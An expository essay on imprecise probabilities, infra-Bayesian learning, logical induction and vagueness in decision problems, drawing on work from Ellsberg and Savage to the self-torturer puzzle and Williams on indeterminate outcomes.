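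People's choices in a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg give some evidence that they have indeterminate credences. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had one exact probability for each colour and maximised their expected gain, the first choice would require red to be more likely than blue, and the second would require it to be less likely. Both choices follow from the worst-case rule, because the lowest possible probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue in the first choice, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow" in the second.

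People may also have these preferences because they suspect that whoever offers the bets has rigged them. Some experiments have found the preferences to be less common than researchers usually assume.

Credal sets can also make learning impossible. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent's probability that the coin favours heads ranges from 0.01 to 0.99. After four heads, the lower end rises to about 0.985. But if the range starts at exactly 0 to 1, it stays there however many heads appear, because the set always includes starting probabilities so close to 0 that the evidence hardly raises them. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result as appropriate for complete ignorance, and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range in practice.

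### Hypotheses that leave things out

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, uses sets of probabilities to deal with a different problem, which is that an agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and learns which ones predict best. The usual guarantees that it will learn to act well assume that the true environment is on the list. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because the world is computationally far more complex than the agent and also contains it.

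Their solution is to use hypotheses that leave things out. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but can't assign exact probabilities to what people will do. Its hypothesis therefore gives a set of probability distributions for each action. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. On each occasion, the environment may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may depend on what the robot has done before.

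A hypothesis of this kind can be true without being complete. Suppose a delivery robot's hypothesis is that at least 70% of deliveries by the river path arrive on time, whatever the pedestrians do. This can be true even though it contains no model of pedestrians. If the robot earns 1 for each on-time delivery, the river path's worst-case value under this hypothesis is 0.7 per delivery. The robot can earn more if more than 70% of deliveries arrive on time.

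Appel and Kosoy measure performance by regret. For a true hypothesis and T rounds, this is

T × (highest worst-case reward of any action) − (expected total reward),

in whichever environment consistent with the hypothesis makes the difference largest. They call a problem learnable if regret grows no faster than some power of T below 1, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

One part of their algorithm makes predictions, and the other chooses actions that either earn close to the best guaranteed reward or help to separate hypotheses that the predictions don't yet distinguish. The predictions are prices in an imaginary betting market, where each hypothesis has a bettor. The algorithm sets the prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. The predictions can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis, because its bettor would keep making money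 until it had more than the total wealth in the market. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, which keeps the predictions from being too optimistic.

With N hypotheses and an accepted failure probability of δ, the total prediction error is at most ln(2N/δ), where the error in each round is between 0 and 1. For a 1% chance of failure, this limit is about 12 with a thousand hypotheses and about 19 with a million, regardless of the number of rounds.

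Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound is 10 times as large and the old one about 22 times as large.

The improvement may take a long time to appear. Part of it comes from the new result's stricter limit on rewards, which removes a factor of H. If we apply that limit to both bounds and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound becomes lower after S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for a small task with 10 states and 4 actions. The algorithm is a way to cope with a world too complex to model, but it is not computationally efficient and may need more computation than a limited agent has. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast algorithm could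 achieve regret that grows only with √T.

### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot-machine arms. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second paid 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round in any way, so past results could not be used to predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average payoff of at least 0.4 per round. At worst, it averaged 0.3 less per round than the better arm would have paid. A Bayesian agent that chose the first arm could average 0.5 less.

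But the Bayesian agents in this test were certain of one particular pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also have chosen the second arm.

In another test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was which, but judged its choices by the worst case over safe and risky worlds. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that assigned a definite probability to the world being risky.

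| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret, with a median of 39.6, equal to the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

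A Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap with only a rough prior. The regret figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. At that rate, an agent that knows which arm pays more often gains 0.4 per pull by choosing it in a safe world and loses 9.6 per pull in a risky one. A Bayesian agent would therefore avoid that arm if its prior gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects an agent from a confident mistake about the risk, but a moderately cautious prior would also protect it.

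### Exact probabilities for uncomputed facts

Logical induction gives an agent with limited computing time exact probabilities instead of sets of probabilities. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for reasoning about mathematical claims that the agent hasn't yet proved or disproved. Each day, the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for a share in each claim, and this price is its probability for the claim. A share is worth 1 dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The agent must set prices so that no trader with a fast method for choosing its trades can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

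Suppose the reasoner has to price each of a long series of claims that some digit of π is 7 before it can compute that digit. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. If the reasoner kept pricing these claims at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each one. About a tenth of the claims would turn out to be true, so the trader would make an average of 10 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. If no fast method can find a pattern in the digits, the prices have to approach 10 cents. Once the reasoner has computed a digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

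The method can even handle a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. For a series of such sentences about later and later days, the prices approach 50 cents. To guarantee that the market can balance, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price at which the market balances.

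Logical induction therefore shows that an agent can be uncertain about facts it hasn't computed and still assign them exact probabilities on any given day, though it may revise them later.

These exact probabilities have limited significance, though, because the requirement concerns only the long run. Two reasoners can both satisfy it even if today one gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. A critic could say that the agent is justified only in a range of probabilities, and that the exact number depends on arbitrary details of its programming. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

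The two approaches also have features in common. Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a prediction market partly from this line of work, and although the hypotheses in their market are sets, its predictions are exact probabilities.

### Bets in sequence and unwelcome evidence

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational credences have to be exact. In Mahtani's version of the argument, an agent's probability for some claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and the agent knows it will be offered two bets in turn. Bet A loses £10 if H is true and wins £15 if it is false. Bet B wins £15 if H is true and loses £10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of £5, so it seems irrational to refuse both. Yet the expected gain ranges from −£5 to £12.50 for A and from −£7.50 to £10 for B. If the agent considers each bet separately, it must refuse both under the worst-case rule and may refuse both under the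 permissive rule.

An agent that uses the worst-case rule can avoid refusing both bets by thinking ahead. It can foresee that if it refuses A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because accepting B then guarantees £5, while refusing B could leave it with an expected loss of £5. It should therefore accept A. Elga later conceded that some rules for imprecise credences do rule out refusing both bets. Defenders of the permissive rule can require the agent's whole sequence of choices to be best under a single distribution, and refusing both is not best under any distribution.

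This reply works well for an agent that can plan and remember, but less well for one that can't. A robot that has forgotten whether it accepted A can't tell whether B would complete a safe pair or be a gamble on its own.

Another objection concerns dilation, in which new evidence widens a range of credences. Suppose you have no evidence about some claim P, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over a fair coin. She writes "P" on the heads side if P is true and on the tails side if it is false, and writes "not P" on the other side. She then tosses the coin, and it lands with "P" facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if P is true, so your credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0 to 1. It would have widened in the same way if "not P" had landed facing up.

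This seems strange, because the word on the coin doesn't seem to give you any evidence about whether it landed heads. Defenders of credal sets reply that it would if you knew more about P. If P were "you have just won the lottery", seeing "P" would make you almost sure that the coin had landed tails. When you know nothing about P, you don't know whether seeing "P" favors heads or tails.

The reply makes dilation understandable, but dilation can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose you could pay 4 for a bet that pays 10 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the expected gain is 1. After you look, it ranges from −4 to 6 whichever word you see, so you refuse the bet under the worst-case rule. You would therefore do better not to look, even though looking is free. An agent with exact probabilities never expects to do better by avoiding free information.

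Infra-Bayesian updating can avoid this problem. As Aryal and colleagues explain, when an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of what they contributed to its expected reward. Suppose you plan to accept the bet whichever word you see, and let x be the probability of P. The cases where "P" lands facing up contribute 5x − 2 to the plan's expected gain, and the cases where "not P" does contribute 3 − 5x, so the total is always 1. If you see "P" and refuse, only 3 − 5x is left, which could be as low as −2, so you keep to the plan. The drawback is that the agent has to track what would have happened if it had seen something else.

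### Exact edges and extra work

If an exact probability of 0.45 is too precise for someone's belief about rain, it seems odd to replace it with a range from exactly 0.3 to exactly 0.6. In the earlier bet, the exact edges matter little when the price is 4. But when the price is 2.95, an agent following the worst-case rule accepts if the lower edge is 0.30 and refuses if it is 0.29. A set of sets could blur the edges, but it has exact edges too, so the problem recurs, as in higher-order vagueness.

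Lyon suggests a fuzzy credal set, to which distributions can belong to varying degrees. For Lyon's own belief that it would rain that day, the degrees of membership follow a smooth curve that peaks at 0.8, with no abrupt edge. But the curve itself is exact, and Lyon admits that the evidence can't distinguish it from slightly different curves. Lyon therefore treats all these representations as imperfect models of a vague state of mind. The philosopher David Christensen compared a range of credences to the latitudes on a map of a lake. The lake has no exact northernmost point, but giving two latitudes describes its extent much better than giving one.

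That defence is reasonable, but it means the vagueness is in the belief, not the credal set. A set with exact edges is coarse rather than vague, so replacing one probability with a set of them doesn't by itself make an agent's beliefs vague.

Using sets of probabilities can save an agent work. If the agent knows that X has a probability of 0.6 and Y has a probability of 0.7, but not how they are related, it can quickly work out that the probability of both being true must be between 0.3 and 0.6. It can then use that range without investigating how X and Y are related.

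With more propositions, however, the edges of a range can be very hard to find. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a long list of propositions, so its credal set contains every distribution over them. Its highest probability for a complicated formula is then 1 if some combination of truth values makes the formula true, and 0 if none does. To find this edge, the agent must solve the same logic puzzle that made exact inference hard. Credal sets can also have a huge number of corners. An agent with a separate range for each of 50 independent propositions may have to consider 2^50 combinations of endpoints. Aryal and colleagues kept their agent's calculations manageable by storing only the corners of its sets and using small problems.

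Computing limits are therefore a weak reason to prefer credal sets. Sets help when a rough range is enough and is easy to find, but finding the best possible range can take as much computation as finding an exact probability.

### Is vagueness a degree of truth?

Credal sets and logical induction both assume that the claims an agent is unsure about are either true or false. Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, who both work on AI alignment theory, disagree about whether this assumption suits vague claims.

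Ngo thinks claims can be true to a degree. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true. A friend's prediction that "humanity will be extinct in 100 years" might be true in some senses and false in others if, by then, people have all uploaded their minds to computers. There may be no fact about whether it came true, because the friend never considered that possibility. Ngo doesn't think existing systems of fuzzy logic are very useful. He would prefer to judge how well a whole model, such as a spherical model of the Earth, fits the world. He thinks Bayesianism works best when exactly one of the available hypotheses is exactly true.

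Wentworth thinks ordinary probability can handle these cases. An agent can treat the meaning of "extinct" as a hidden variable in its model of the world. The conversation and the friend's later explanations are evidence about this variable, but some uncertainty may remain even if the agent knows the complete physical state of the world.

His example of such a variable is the temperature of an ideal gas. In the standard model, temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knows every velocity can estimate the temperature closely but not exactly. With a hundred particles, the estimate is typically off by about 8%. Nothing exists in this model besides the particles, so no other evidence could reduce the uncertainty.

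Ngo replies that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. Suppose Wentworth gives "the Earth is a sphere" a probability between 0.8 and 0.9. If the Earth is a sphere, every point on its surface is equally far from its centre, so by the laws of probability he should give this second claim at least as high a probability. But the second claim is clearly false, since the Earth has mountains.

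The example isn't decisive. Wentworth could say that "sphere" has a loose meaning in the first claim and a strict one in the definition, and that the Earth is almost certainly not a sphere in the strict sense. The same difficulty arises for degrees of truth. In the usual fuzzy logics, "if the Earth is a sphere, all points on its surface are equally far from its centre" is completely true only if the second half is at least as true as the first. Ngo's preference for judging whole models avoids this difficulty, but he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure a model's degree of truth.

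Wentworth's approach also handles related borderline cases better than fuzzy logic does. Suppose one pavement has 14 people and another of the same size has 15, and "crowded" is true to a degree of 0.5 for the first and 0.55 for the second. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, "A and B" is as true as the less true of its two halves. "The first pavement is crowded and the second is not" would then be true to a degree of 0.45, though it seems completely false. In Wentworth's approach, the agent is instead uncertain where the threshold for "crowded" lies, and the claim has a probability of 0 because no threshold makes 14 people a crowd but not 15.

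The harder question for Wentworth is what the remaining uncertainty is about. Even knowing every physical fact about the pavement and the speaker wouldn't settle a bet on whether 14 people make the pavement crowded. Wentworth accepts that nothing would resolve the uncertainty, and says that a variable in an agent's model needn't correspond to anything in the world. But then a credence of 0.5 in "crowded" isn't a degree of belief about the pavement, and it is unclear why the agent should treat it like its credence in rain. Ngo has since suggested that uncertainty arises when people use a fixed language, while vagueness also involves choosing which language to use.

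Neither side attributes vagueness to a lack of computing power. Wentworth's argument is about an agent that already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Even such an agent could not find out what Ngo's friend meant by "extinct" if the friend had never decided.

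## Decision problems with inexact situations and goals

Suppose the robot's operator, like Ngo's friend, has never decided what she means by "crowded". If she tells the robot to avoid crowded pavements, its decision problem may be inexact before it measures or computes anything. Or there may be an exact problem that neither she nor the robot knows how to write down. Which of these is true could differ for each part of the problem: the options, the possible situations, the outcomes, and the ranking of the outcomes.

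Of the four parts of a decision problem, the options are the least likely to be vague. The phrase "slow down" is vague, but the robot has to send its motors a particular command. It is less clear whether the other three parts are precise.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage's 1954 book on decision theory describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelette and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Savage lists two situations, a good egg and a rotten egg. But eggs vary in freshness, and many other facts could affect how the omelette turns out. Savage used "grand world" for a description that leaves nothing out and "small world" for a simplified one like this, in which each situation stands for a huge number of grand-world situations.

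Nobody can plan a whole life in the grand world, so people make their decisions in small worlds. Savage could not say how people should choose a small world, and suspected that complete and sharply defined principles for choosing one might be impossible.

A small world is coarse but not vague, because every grand-world situation belongs to exactly one of its situations. "Fewer than 15 people" and "15 people or more" form a small world for the robot, but "not crowded" and "crowded" do not until someone decides where a pavement with 14 people belongs. Thresholds of 14, 15 and 16 would produce slightly different small worlds, and Savage's theory would work equally well in all of them, so the vagueness is in the choice of a small world.

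Savage's theory does include an underlying exact problem, because the grand world has no borderline cases. If the operator could rank the outcomes of every exact arrangement of people, she would not need the word "crowded". So whether her problem is exact depends mostly on whether she has such a ranking.

### Agents whose words divide the world differently

The operator and the robot may also divide the situations differently. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) study this in *Do You Know What I Mean?* with an example about the price of oil. One agent describes the price in steps of $10, and the other in steps of 100 yuan, each worth $15 in the example. "Between ¥500 and ¥700" therefore means between $75 and $105, which the dollar agent cannot express in steps of $10.

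Guerdjikova and colleagues give the dollar agent two approximations of the yuan statement. The inner translation is the most general dollar statement that implies the yuan statement, "between $80 and $100". The outer translation is the most specific dollar statement that the yuan statement implies, "between $70 and $110". If the dollar agent assigns them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, its probability for the yuan statement can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Some statements translate exactly, such as "between ¥400 and ¥600", which is "between $60 and $90". The two scales share a mark every $30, so the agents can both express any statement whose boundaries are multiples of $30.

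An agent may also be unaware that something is possible. Oil prices briefly fell below zero early in the Covid pandemic. Suppose only the yuan agent knows that prices can be negative, and says "below ¥200". The inner translation is "below $30", but there is no outer translation, because nothing the dollar agent can say covers a negative price. Guerdjikova and colleagues therefore add a catch-all that includes everything the agent is aware of and possibly more.

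The inner and outer translations resemble the lower and upper sets in Xiao's model and also have exact edges. The dollar agent is in doubt only from $70 to $80 and from $100 to $110, so the translation is coarse but not vague.

The main theorem is that a translation meeting three conditions exists exactly when both languages describe parts of a single joint set of situations. So if two agents can translate each other's languages consistently, both languages describe parts of one exact set of situations, even if neither agent can fully describe it.

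This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that vagueness belongs to the decision problem, because the model's assumptions already exclude vagueness. Every statement is either true or false in every situation, and the agents see all the logical consequences of what they believe. If one of the languages contained the word "crowded", the joint set could include two situations with the same 14 people in the same places but with the pavement crowded in only one of them. That difference would be much like Wentworth's hidden variable, and it would be just as unclear what it stood for.

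### Agents inside their environments

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, argue that an agent computed inside its environment always has less capacity than the environment. Their example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares. Each square's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, the grid can run any computer program, including an agent that takes in observations, updates its memory and acts. Such an agent occupies a finite patch of the grid.

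The size of the patch limits what the agent can remember and compute. A memory of 100 squares has 2^100 possible states. A region of 101 squares has twice as many, so the agent can't have a separate memory state for each state of the region. A larger agent could, but there would always be another region too large for it. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that no such agent can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

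They also prove that an agent does worse if it stops learning, but this result depends on the goal they give the agent, which they call interactivity. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but becomes much easier to predict from its past behaviour. In experiments, they measure interactivity by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so we can learn little from the theorem about a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels.

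An agent with less capacity than its environment can also sometimes describe that environment exactly. If every square outside the agent were white, even a tiny agent could store an exact description of the grid. But an agent can't assume its world is this simple, especially if the world contains other agents as complicated as itself. One response is to use infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave out whatever the agent can't model.

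This argument strongly supports the claim that limited agents can't avoid some imprecision, but it doesn't support the claim that their problems are vague, because every square is definitely black or white and the rule determines exactly what happens next. Someone outside the grid could write down the agent's full decision problem, though the agent never could.

### Where a model breaks down

An agent that can't represent its whole environment has to use simplified models, which work only under certain conditions. In *Vagueness from the Breakdown of Fault-Tolerant Models*, Muthukrishnan (2024) argues that the limits of these conditions are vague, even in physics.

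Textbooks often treat a pendulum as if its swings took the same time whatever their size. This is accurate for small swings. If the pendulum swings 10 degrees to each side, each swing takes about 0.2% longer than this simple model predicts. The error is 0.8% at 20 degrees, 4% at 45 degrees and 18% at 90 degrees. The error grows smoothly, and there is no angle at which the model suddenly stops being valid.

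Muthukrishnan's main example is a star with a small inner planet and a large outer one, like Earth and Jupiter. A model that leaves out the outer planet may predict the inner planet's orbit well or badly, depending on the details of the system. There is no exact point at which this simpler model stops agreeing with one that includes all three bodies. Muthukrishnan counts this as true vagueness, not just coarse description.

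Muthukrishnan explains vagueness by arguing that good models are fault-tolerant, an engineering term for systems that keep working when something goes wrong. A robust model still works after a small change in conditions, so it seems that no small change could make it invalid, which is the premise of a sorites argument. As conditions get worse, a good model becomes gradually less accurate instead of failing suddenly, and this creates borderline cases. Physicists can use a better model for those cases, but that model's limits are also unclear, which produces higher-order vagueness. Muthukrishnan thinks ordinary words carry small models too. Someone who calls an object solid, for example, expects it to resist being pushed out of shape.

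The pendulum suggests a different source for the vagueness, because the model's error is an exact function of the angle and the only unsettled question is how much error is too much. A clockmaker who could accept an error of 0.1%, or nearly a minute and a half a day, would have to keep the swings below about 7 degrees. Once she has set that tolerance, "valid" has a sharp boundary. Fault tolerance doesn't rule out sharp limits either, since a bridge can have an exact weight limit even though it wouldn't collapse under one more kilogram. So fault tolerance explains why physicists can manage without an exact boundary, but the boundary is vague only because their purposes don't determine one.

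### Fuzzy goals and constraints

One response to a vague purpose is to express it in numbers. Bellman and Zadeh (1970), in *Decision-Making in a Fuzzy Environment*, proposed a way to do this when goals or constraints have no sharp boundaries, even if the system itself is precise. One of their examples is the requirement that a cost not be "substantially higher" than some fixed amount.

Each option x gets a score G(x) between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the goal, and a score C(x) for how well it meets the constraint. Its overall score is the lower of the two:

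D(x) = min(G(x), C(x)).

The agent chooses the option with the highest D. Suppose the operator wants the robot to arrive soon and to avoid crowds, and there are three routes:

| Route | Arrives soon | Avoids crowds | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High street | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Park | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| River path | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The robot should go through the park.

Taking the minimum uses only each option's worst score. If the park became empty, its score for avoiding crowds would rise from 0.7 to 1, but its overall score would still be 0.6. A route that scored 0.6 on both counts would beat one that scored 0.59 and 1. Other rules let a high score make up for a low one. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.27, 0.42 and 0.36, so the park still wins, but averaging them gives 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65, so the park and the river path tie.

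The result also depends on how the operator scores journey times. Suppose she gives a score of 1 for arriving within 15 minutes, 0 for taking 40 minutes or more, and a proportional score in between. The scores in the table then correspond to journeys of 17.5, 25 and 30 minutes. If she lowers the upper limit from 40 minutes to 28, the scores for arriving soon become about 0.81, 0.23 and 0. The order of the routes by speed hasn't changed, but the high street now has the highest overall score, 0.3. The meaning of "soon" may not determine which limit is right.

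She could survey people instead. Suppose 60% say the robot would arrive soon if it went through the park, and 70% say this route avoids crowds. The proportion who agree with both statements could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and the minimum rule always uses the highest figure. For the river path, the range is from 30% to 40%. So more people might agree with both statements about the river path than about the park.

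Once the operator has chosen her scores, the problem is exact. The scores may approximate an exact ranking of journey times and crowd sizes that she already had, or create one if she had none. Bellman and Zadeh show how to act on a vague goal by replacing it with a precise one, but their method can't determine whether she had a precise goal before she chose the scores.

### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn published a puzzle about someone who knows what she wants but can't find a good place to stop. As Elson describes it in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, she wears a device that she can never remove, which passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week she can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between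 neighbouring settings, although the higher settings are agonising.

Each week, it seems reasonable for her to take the money. But if she always does, she will end up with $10 million and unbearable pain, and would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. So she prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Her preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them.

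Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the puzzle remains even if each turn hurts very slightly more, so it doesn't arise only because her perception is limited. Many people would still accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum of money, but wouldn't accept a life of agony for any amount.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that she is pursuing what they call vague projects, which are not completed at any definite moment. Their main example is writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon, a writer could read one more newspaper article before going back to work and still finish the book. The same is true on every other occasion, but if she always read another article, she would never finish it.

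They contrast this with someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and passes seven shops that sell it. If she has walked past six, she has to stop at the seventh. The writer never reaches a point where her project depends on what she does next.

According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, a vague project comes with one requirement and many permissions. Someone writing a book, for example, must do enough work overall to produce an acceptable one. She is also permitted to work on it at particular moments, even when she would rather be doing something else and a little less work would make no difference. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

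The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. The money project requires her to turn the dial at least a few times, and the other permits her to stop after that. No setting is best, and she is rational if she stops at any setting that is acceptable for both projects.

On their account, the answer changes if the self-torturer is offered only one turn. They describe a man with chronic back pain who could receive $100,000 for a single injection that would make the pain imperceptibly worse. They think he should accept, even if his pain is already at a level where it would make sense for the self-torturer to stop. Standard decision theory can't treat the two cases differently, because it evaluates each choice by its outcome and ignores how the person reached that point.

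This account gives the agent little guidance in difficult cases, since "acceptable" is also vague. Tenenbaum and Raffman admit that there may be no procedure for determining what someone with vague projects should do in every situation. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, questions whether such projects are vague at all. It suggests that the interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that less pain is always better, with no threshold to reach. It also calls it strange for a writer to aim at a vague level of sufficiency. If the self-torturer's aims are only graded, an exact trade-off between them may exist.

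### Is there a best place to stop?

There is a simple argument that at least one of the turns must be a mistake. If all 1,000 turns together do more harm than the money does good, then the average turn does more harm than its share of the money does good. This follows only if the value of the whole series is the sum of the values of its turns. Someone who thinks an increase in current does no harm unless she can feel it will deny that the values add up this way.

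Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy give a reason to accept it. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's report of their argument, the self-torturer first tries the settings in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. This is evidence that the next setting hurts more, even if, as with the water baths, she can't tell the two apart directly. She should therefore expect each turn to cause a little more pain, and at some point the extra pain will outweigh the extra money.

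Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now, not about how often she would use a particular description. They also describe a smoker for whom every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of cancer. The smoker faces the same choice each time, so standard theory seems to allow only two policies, always smoking or never smoking. They think it can also be rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. But their argument depends on the pleasure staying the same. If the tenth cigarette is less enjoyable than the first, someone who maximises expected utility can stop after nine.

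Elson argues that there is a best stopping point by treating the puzzle as a sorites argument. His first example is a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. In a precise version, a cairn needs 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour to move, and nightfall is ten hours away. The shepherd should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work. If nothing settles how many stones make a cairn, it is unclear when he should start, but it doesn't follow that he should always wait. That conclusion depends on the claim that one stone never makes a difference, which is the false premise of an ordinary sorites argument.

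For the self-torturer, Elson gives a similar precise version, in which each setting adds 5 units of value in money and the pain grows exponentially. His formulas give these values:

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 305.4 | −205.4 |

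She should stop at 10. Real people don't have such exact preferences, so in practice there would be a range of settings that might be best. Any particular one of them would seem implausible as the turning point, but it would still be false that turning the dial is always better.

If epistemicists are right about vagueness, one exact setting is best, but she doesn't know which. If they are wrong, some setting in the range is best, but it is indeterminate which. Elson thinks that in either case she should pick any setting in the range, because any setting outside it is definitely not the best.

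This is similar to Tenenbaum and Raffman's advice but permits fewer stopping points. With Elson's numbers, setting 5 is clearly worse than setting 10. Tenenbaum and Raffman could still count stopping there as rational if setting 5 gave her enough money and little enough pain, just as a writer can be rational without writing the best book she could.

Elson doesn't claim to have solved the whole puzzle. He still finds it hard to see how the self-torturer could ever be justified in refusing $10,000 if she can't feel the difference between two settings.

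Some philosophers try to explain why she should stop without relying on a best setting. According to White (2017), the most common approach is that she should adopt a reasonable plan at the start and stick to it. Michael Bratman argues that if she plans to stop at 25 but then continues, she can expect to go all the way to the top and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person could stop at 26, where she would have more money and couldn't distinguish the pain from the pain at 25. White considers both the planning approach and their account incomplete. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts for the sake of argument that another turn always satisfies her preferences better, but argues that it still isn't always what she ought to do.

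### When it is indeterminate which option is best

An outcome can also be vague, even when the agent knows every relevant physical fact. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, gives the example of a man called Alpha who is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. A person called Omega will come out, so changed that it is indeterminate whether he is still Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest some money now that will make Omega rich, or he can reject the investment and spend the money on a party. He can't do something indeterminate between the two. Williams gives the outcomes these values:

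| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 |

If the machine instead had a 50% chance of killing Alpha and replacing him with someone else, Alpha could calculate averages. Investing would be worth 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But Williams argues that Alpha cannot combine the columns this way when there is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha.

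Williams builds on supervaluationism and calls each acceptable way of settling the question a sharpening. Omega is Alpha on some sharpenings but not on others. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening, much like the permissive rule for sets of probabilities. Under a further rule, Randomize, he should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the proportion of sharpenings on which it is best.

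It matters in practice whether Alpha is ignorant of a fact or there is no fact to know. If he has a 50% chance of surviving, he should invest if Omega's riches are worth more than 20 units. If it is indeterminate whether he survives, and half of the sharpenings count Omega as Alpha, then under Randomize he should invest with a probability of 50%, whether the riches are worth 20 units or a million.

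Elson gives an example that makes this hard to accept. One option is certain to be worth 80, and it is indeterminate whether the other is worth 100 or 10. Elson thinks the agent should take the 80. Under Randomize, the agent would sometimes take the other option, because it is best on any sharpening that values it at 100. Elson's answer seems better, but it requires some way to weigh the sharpenings against each other, which Williams rejects.

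Random choices can also conflict over time. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money if he cancels. Cancelling is worth 5 if Omega is Alpha and −95 if he isn't, so it beats keeping the investment on the sharpenings where he isn't. But investing and then cancelling leaves Alpha 5 units worse off on every sharpening than rejecting the investment at the start. Williams therefore has Alpha discard any sharpening that conflicts with what he has already done. Once he has invested, only the sharpenings on which he is Omega remain, so he refuses to cancel.

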